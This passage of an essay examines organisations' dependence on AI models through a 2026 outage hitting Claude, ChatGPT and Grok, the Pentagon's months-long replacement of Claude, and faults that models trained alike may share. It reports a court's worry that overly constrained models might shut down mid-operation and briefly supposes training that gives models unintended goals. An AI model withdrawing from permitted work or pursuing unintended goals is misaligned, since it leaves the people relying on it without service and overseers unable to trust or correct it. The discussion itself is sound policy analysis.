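Claude, ChatGPT and Grok were therefore all having problems for about an hour. An office that used Claude as its main system and ChatGPT as its backup would have had neither working properly for an hour and a half.

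The outages were partial. Monitor describes Claude and ChatGPT as slow or unstable, so some requests probably went through. Most Claude models had recovered by 17:49 Slovenian time, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had not (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). Google never reported a Gemini outage, although user complaints rose sharply for a while. Monitor says that Grok's developer, xAI, reported no fault, but Schoon says the service was still listing an outage.

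Neither account gives a cause. Anthropic identified its problem within 15 minutes and OpenAI within half an hour, but Monitor doesn't explain what either company found or whether the problems were connected. Pure coincidence would be surprising, because if each of three services were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year. Services may fail more often at busy times of day, or they might share a cloud or network supplier, and either would make an overlap more likely. People who couldn't use Claude may also have moved to the other services and overloaded them. The order of the failures would fit that last explanation, but neither report confirms it.

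The cause matters to anyone who plans to switch suppliers. If displaced users overloaded the other services, a second supplier is a good fallback only while few other customers have the same plan. A staffing agency that has promised the same 20 experts to two insurers has the same problem if both need them at once.

Monitor remarks that the world did not stop, though programmers had to write their own code again. That is mildly reassuring at best, since few organisations would suffer serious harm from three slow hours.

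### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The US Department of Defense had much longer to replace an AI model, and the change was still difficult. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its work over to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). In early March the Pentagon formally told Anthropic that it was a "supply chain risk" (Toropin, Associated Press, 2026).

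Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff used it to summarise information, more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons. Installing a different model would take minutes, but staff would need far longer to rebuild everything they had attached to Claude and to learn what mistakes its replacement made. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies overreliance on machines, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. If she is right, even good supervisors will be partly out of practice when they first change models.

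Users described their experiences to Reuters in a report that appeared in Air Force Times. One official said staff were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to search large data sets, work they had previously given to Claude. This is a rare report of people taking a task back from a modern AI model, but it doesn't show how much slower or less accurate they were. Developers disliked losing the agents they had built to sift data. Palantir, whose Maven software helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, had to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its system.

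Others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the dispute would end before the deadline. They had a direct order, a deadline and other tools, but still put off the withdrawal. A fallback drill would not have revealed this reluctance, because in a drill somebody else switches off the AI.

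By September 10, 195 days after Hegseth's order, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and the rest was due to follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, for the 90% figure. The department had narrowly missed its six-month deadline, but it had moved faster than one contractor's chief executive predicted when he told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

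Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference largely on the government's restricted software, which couldn't run agents or read an inbox.

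The legal dispute outlasted most of the work. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August. But the Pentagon had used two laws, and on September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the blacklisting under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The judges worried that a supplier would withdraw its AI from the customer. Changing suppliers removes only part of that danger, because another company's model can shut down too.

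The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms because OpenAI, Google and xAI wanted its business. Its staff's ability to work without AI seems to have mattered little. Competition between suppliers can therefore provide some of the bargaining power that human competence would, at lower cost. But the Pentagon had more than six months to make the change. As far as the public record shows, a sudden outage in February would have left its classified networks with no other large language model. Michael himself called relying on one model a mistake. A second model can serve as a fallback only if it has security approval, connections to the organisation's data and some trained users before the first one fails.

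### Faults that models share

A second supplier protects an office if the first goes bankrupt, raises its price or releases a bad update, but not if both suppliers' models share a fault. Developers train models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so two models might well misread the same new benefit rule.

Suppose each of two models wrongly refuses 1% of claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one claim in 10,000. An office that ran every claim through both and looked into the disagreements would find almost every mistake. If the models always make the same mistakes, they will agree on all 100 wrongful refusals a day. Comparing the models would reveal none of these mistakes, and switching from one to the other would fix none of them.

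The office could estimate how often both models fail together by testing them on a thousand old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. The estimate would apply to familiar cases, but not to a rule that is new to both models.

The overlap is most serious when people withdraw an AI because they no longer trust it. If they discovered that a common training method could give models unintended goals, every model trained that way would be suspect, including the backup. A legal order against all such models would also rule out the backup. The cheap arrangement of ten experts and a second AI would then fail, because the experts could decide only a small fraction of the urgent claims themselves.
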